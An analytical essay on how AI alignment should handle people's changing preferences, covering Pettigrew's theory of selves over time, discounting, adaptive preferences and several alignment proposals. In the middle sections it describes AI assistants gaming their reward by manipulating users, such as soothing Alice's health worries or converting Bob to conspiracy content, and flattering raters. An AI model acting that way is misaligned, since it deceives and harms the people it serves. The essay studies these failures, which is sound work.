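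A common objection is that someone who knew everything might have tastes so refined that her advice would be useless to an ordinary person. The usual reply is that the advisor recommends what would suit the ordinary person, not herself. A harder problem is how to apply such abstract principles in practice, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, finds far from clear. An observer has some evidence for predicting what Miriam would think with better information, but very little for predicting what she would think after perfect reflection, where he may just be describing his own opinions.

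### A mixture of past, present and future selves

Pettigrew's own proposal treats a person as a group made up of her selves at different times. When she chooses, she should use an average of all their values:

U(o) = Σ αᵢUᵢ(o)

Here Uᵢ(o) is how much the person's self at time i values outcome o, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. The person should use only her present beliefs to judge how likely each outcome is, because they already reflect what she learned earlier. Her present values don't reflect her earlier values in the same way.

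The judgement sum is a special case that leaves out past selves and discounts future ones geometrically, and Pettigrew rejects both restrictions.

Pettigrew illustrates his argument about past preferences with Blandine, who spent years preparing for a career in music and gave up time with friends to practise and study. She recently lost interest in music and now wants to study particle physics. Her earlier studying helped her win a university place. Pettigrew argues that someone who has benefited fairly from certain sacrifices by her past selves owes it to them to give their preferences some weight, much as a student might owe something to a grandmother who worked to pay for the family's education.

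An obvious objection is that the grandmother never gave up her hopes, whereas Blandine did. Pettigrew replies that the earlier Blandines never gave up their hopes either, because each stopped existing with her values intact. That reply will convince only someone who already thinks of Blandine as a series of selves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that dividing people this way ignores the practical unity that makes someone a single person.

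For future selves, Pettigrew draws on Derek Parfit's idea that a person has reason to care more about the selves to whom she has stronger psychological connections. The philosopher Arif Ahmed pointed out that these connections don't fade at a constant rate, because trivial memories disappear within minutes while character lasts for decades. Suppose half of a person's connections lose 50% of their strength each year and the other half lose 1%. Their total strength falls by about 25% in the first year but by only about 1% in the tenth, so no single δ can reproduce the decline.

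Ahmed concluded that people who discount like this are irrational, because a trader could exploit them. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who prefers one musical in the morning and another in the afternoon. This person pays a little for a ticket to the first, then pays again to swap it for a ticket to the second, which was originally available for nothing. Pettigrew accepts that changing weights expose people to such losses but denies that this makes them irrational. A person with fixed preferences would do better with this pair of offers but worse with others. If there were only the morning offer, for example, someone who always preferred the second musical would choose a ticket that the person whose preferences change did not want at the time.

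The more serious complaint is that the theory leaves too much open. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, considers Fernando, who can sign a binding promise to give 10% of his pension to charity. He now wants to sign, but knows that once he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. The requirement that weights add up to 1 doesn't settle whether he should sign. Pettigrew's further advice, to give more weight to closely connected selves, favours signing. But Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants portraits now and will want to give to charity later. The same advice favours the portraits, although her later values seem morally better. If that is a reason to give them more weight, the weights depend on what the values are as well as when she holds them.

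A plan can also have a high average even though one self is very unhappy. In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) consider an assistant that books restaurants for five friends. They suggest scoring its record after every ten dinners and multiplying the scores, as if each friend were a new person at each check. If we apply this method to one person with two selves, a plan that gives them 8 and 2 has a higher average than one that gives them 5 and 4, but a lower product (16 against 20). Multiplying protects the self who would do worst, but someone still has to decide how many selves there are.

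### Waiting for the final judgement

The choice of δ may matter less when δ is close to 1. As δ approaches 1, any temporary opinion loses its influence, but whether V becomes what the person thinks in the end depends on how her judgements develop. The following results come from the formula for the judgement sum, not from a published study.

If her judgements settle, V approaches the settled judgement as δ approaches 1, but slowly. Suppose her judgements range from −1 to +1 and settle after n steps. V can then differ from the final judgement by as much as 2(1 − δⁿ). Guaranteeing a difference of no more than 0.1 requires δⁿ to be at least 0.95, which means a half-life at least about 13.5 times as long as she takes to settle. For someone who settles after 30 years, that is roughly 400 years.

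Nobody lives that long, and the sum has no natural way to handle death. If it counts her last judgement for ever, V still approaches that judgement as δ approaches 1. If it stops when she dies and the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, every remaining year gets equal weight in the same limit. Suppose a man approves of his career for 40 more years and then regrets it for his last ten. The first method gives −1 and the second gives +0.6. "What he thinks in the end" and "what he thinks over the rest of his life" are different standards, and patience alone isn't a reason to prefer either.

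Some people's judgements never settle. If a man approves of gambling for two months, disapproves for one, and repeats this cycle for ever, then

V = (1 + δ − δ²)/(1 + δ + δ²)

This is 0.40 at δ = 0.9 and 0.34 at δ = 0.99, and it approaches ⅓, his long-run average, as δ approaches 1. But he is always wholly for gambling or wholly against it, so the limit describes how he divides his time, not a view he would reach.

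In a third case V has no limit at all. Suppose the phases keep doubling in length, with approval for one month, disapproval for two, approval for four and so on. As δ approaches 1, V goes on rising and falling for ever. With doubling the movement is tiny, about 0.005 either side of zero, because even a very patient sum blends several phases together. If each phase is ten times as long as the one before, the movement is large:

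| δ (per month) | V when phases grow tenfold |
|---|---|
| 0.975 | +0.44 |
| 0.9975 | −0.44 |
| 0.99975 | +0.44 |

Each increase in patience reverses the answer. No real person lives through such phases, but the example matters for proposals to follow what people would think after unlimited reflection. Those proposals assume that reflection converges, and that it converges on the same point whatever the person happens to read or hear first. If one series of arguments would leave a person a committed vegetarian and another would leave her a contented hunter, each series has a limit, but there is no single view she would reach in the end.

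### Are later judgements better?

A high δ is attractive mainly because people learn. Someone who has tried both city and country life can usually judge them better than someone who has tried only one. But extra time to think improved people's accuracy less than Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues had hoped, and judgements also change for reasons other than learning.

Suppose four women each want a paid job at first. For ten months they rate staying at home at −1, and after that at +1. The first changes her rating because she discovers that she loves looking after her children, the second because hundreds of applications have exhausted her, the third because no employer in her town hires women, and the fourth because her husband tells her false stories about how dangerous offices are. With δ = 0.99 per month, V is +0.81 for all four.

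Philosophers call preferences like the third woman's adaptive because they have narrowed to what is available. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on this problem. It is serious for anyone who measures well-being by satisfaction, because someone who has given up hope may report more satisfaction than someone who is still trying. A high δ makes the problem worse, since the woman's adapted judgement may last for the rest of her life. Yet an observer who ignores every preference formed in hardship would also ignore the preferences of people who have thought about their circumstances and accepted them.

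Addiction can have the same effect on the sum. If a man who disapproves of opioids becomes dependent and then approves of them, a sum that discounts later preferences only slightly will favour the dependence. Ordinary choices can also alter later judgements. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people valued an option more after choosing it, particularly when their original preference was weak. So someone who is glad she moved to Leeds might have been equally glad to have moved to York.

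A person can appear to change values without doing so. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who admires people who face death without religion, but who calls for a priest on his deathbed. Pettigrew suggests that terror has disturbed the usual link between Bill's values and his actions, so that he acts against values he still holds. In another case, Michelangelo's *Pietà* moves Brenda so deeply that she converts, and she is fatally injured on the journey home. When she calls for a priest, she acts on what she now believes, so her request seems to express a real change of values even though it comes as late in life as Bill's.

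An observer could try to repair the judgement sum by giving less weight to judgements with a suspect cause. For the woman whose husband misled her, giving her later judgements no weight would change V from +0.81 to −1. The answer would then depend entirely on which causes the observer decided were suspect. The observer would also need evidence of the cause, which a record of her judgements doesn't contain.

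### When the assistant changes the person

In the cases so far, the person's judgements have changed without the observer's involvement. But an AI system that serves someone for years can influence how her judgements change. If its score rises when she approves of its help, it can raise the score by helping her better or by changing what she approves of.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, gives the example of Alice. For health reasons, she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse if she asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly, free of guilt and truly satisfied,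 though the Alice who made the first request would be horrified.

The judgement sum depends mostly on the first Alice's judgements when δ is near 0 and on the last Alice's when δ is near 1. But the assistant can now partly control which judgements enter the sum. A patient assistant has the most to gain from this, since it can accept a few weeks of disapproval in return for years of approval.

Carroll and colleagues extended the standard model of a system that acts step by step to maximise reward, in which one fixed reward function scores every step. They added a "cognitive state", written θ, which covers the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. If no course of action is best under the reward function of every θ the person could reach, the situation is "normatively ambiguous", and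 someone has to decide which θ's reward function to use.

Bob currently rates conspiracy content at −100. If the system shows it to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each later dose at +100. Doing nothing scores 0. Suppose the system scores each step by Bob's rating at the time and adds up the scores. Converting him then totals 0 over two steps, the same as doing nothing, but more than 0 over three or more. With an endless future and a discount factor of δ, the total is −100 + 100δ/(1 − δ), so the system has an incentive to convert him whenever δ is above 0.5. Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for permanent changes between two sets of preferences: if a person's average reward per step could be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then over a long enough period the best policy will bring about the change.

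Short-sightedness doesn't solve the problem. A system that looks only one step ahead will leave Bob alone, but it will also show people clickbait, which pleases them for a moment and makes them trust it less later. A longer view would reveal that cost. Carroll and colleagues therefore compared eight objectives that a developer might choose:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
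| Real-time reward | The person's at each step, for that step | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, for everything | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start, for everything | It can lock in old views or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | That of the selves the person would have become without the system | It rules out improving on that course, and influence can still pay |
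| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but preferences must develop as they would have without the system | Often the system can do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One evaluation that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every evaluation the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

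Initial reward corresponds to δ = 0. It can keep a person in a life they hate, although it looks safe because a system that ignores later preferences seems to have no reason to change them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial preference will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he rates every day at −10.

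Final reward puts all the weight on a single date, which matches δ approaching 1 only if the person's judgements have already settled. In Bob's case it favours conversion even with only one step, because Bob does the scoring after he has been converted. Carroll and colleagues liken it to the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people rate an answer after reading it. That gives the model an incentive to win them over by any means available, including flattery.

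Privileged reward is another form of the ideal advisor. ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, uses no average. It requires the system to do at least as well as inaction according to every reachable θ, then looks for the best policies that meet this requirement. In effect, each possible self has a veto. Bob's present self vetoes the conspiracy content, which seems right, but a future self could also veto something the person badly needs.

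The mathematics can't show which changes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. For example, Bob could be a pupil who hates piano practice and comes to love it. Their examples are small and invented, and they assume that the system knows how a person's preferences will develop. That assumption strengthens their negative conclusion, because the conflict remains even when the system knows everything about the person. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

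### Limits on influence

Two years later, Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* treated influence on preferences as unavoidable and often good, and criticised ParetoUD because it would so often recommend doing nothing. Their system tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, subject to limits on how it may change her.

One limit, reflective endorsement, requires that when the person looks back at a chosen date T over what has happened, her dissatisfaction stays below a set level. This protects people from outcomes they will regret. By itself, though, it would allow what happened to Alice, because the last Alice has no regrets. Pettigrew describes the same weakness in judging a nudge by whether the person approves of it afterwards, since she may approve only because the nudge changed her values.

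Kanwal and Tran therefore add a second limit, called bounded influence. It restricts the gap between the person's expected preferences under the system and those she would have under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for a teaching program, a human tutor. The gap at any step must not exceed a maximum, and the gaps at all steps must add up to no more than a fixed budget. Suppose a woman's liking for long articles would stay at 60 out of 100 without a recommendation system, but falls to 58, 56 and 54 over three months with it. The gaps are 2, 4 and 6, so the system has used 12 points of its budget.

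The formula has two awkward consequences. First, a lasting change uses up some of the budget every month, however small or welcome it is. If a music course permanently raises someone's liking for Bach by one point, a budget of 50 runs out after 50 months. Second, because the formula compares averages, it can miss large changes. If a system is equally likely to turn a moderate into a fanatic for a cause or a fanatic against it, her average preference might stay the same, and the gap would be zero.

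Other limits in the proposal would help with some of these cases. One requires that the factual errors affecting a person's preferences not be expected to grow, which would count against many conspiracy videos. Another requires the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. Kanwal and Tran say that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's life already includes addiction or discrimination, because she may need help to change course. They do not specify how large each limit should be, which baseline to use or how to measure preferences. They list the ethical decisions that a developer would have to make, but have not yet tested a system that follows the list.

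### Should preferences be the target at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a mistake to start by looking for the right preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values such as honesty, beauty or health. Like Sotala, they object that a ranking alone omits the reasons behind it, so an observer can't tell how to extend it to a new situation or whether to give it any weight.

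Some options may have no ranking. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she faces a serious risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers security without political freedom. She may prefer neither option, yet deny that they are equally good. The judgement sum can't represent this, because it requires a number for each option at every date.

A defender of preferences can say that informed preferences are the ones that should count, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. It deals with Miriam's false belief about flu shots, but it doesn't help with Aneri, whose values would change without her having made any mistake, or with people whose informed preferences have adapted to oppression.

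Their alternative is to train each AI system to meet standards suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. It would admit uncertainty about what a person wants, leave hard choices to her, let her values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others on her behalf. In Alice's case, it might remind her of her earlier request and ask whether she has really changed her mind. No value of δ represents this position, because the standards guide how the assistant acts when her judgements conflict, rather than combining those judgements into one number.

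One objection is that an assistant that must allow acceptable changes and avoid manipulation still needs to know which changes are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to settle such standards collectively, but society's standards change too, and a majority can be wrong about what is good for Alice. Preferences can also serve as a safeguard, because a person can say that she dislikes what an assistant is doing but may have little say over the standards it follows.

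The reply to the second point is that preferences remain important as evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that when people rate a language model's answers, they usually judge whether the answers are helpful, truthful or harmless, so their ratings already teach the model a standard. They also accept that a single reward scale works well enough for limited tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against cost.

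*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces developers' use of preferences in place of values to revealed preference theory, the economic idea that people's choices show what they want. *Position* (2026) argues that even coherent preferences that a community accepts often lead societies into dysfunction. It proposes that AI systems follow the aspirations people have when they reflect on the AI they would want, such as accuracy instead of flattery. This proposal is close to an ideal-advisor theory and raises the same question of who decides what people would aspire to.
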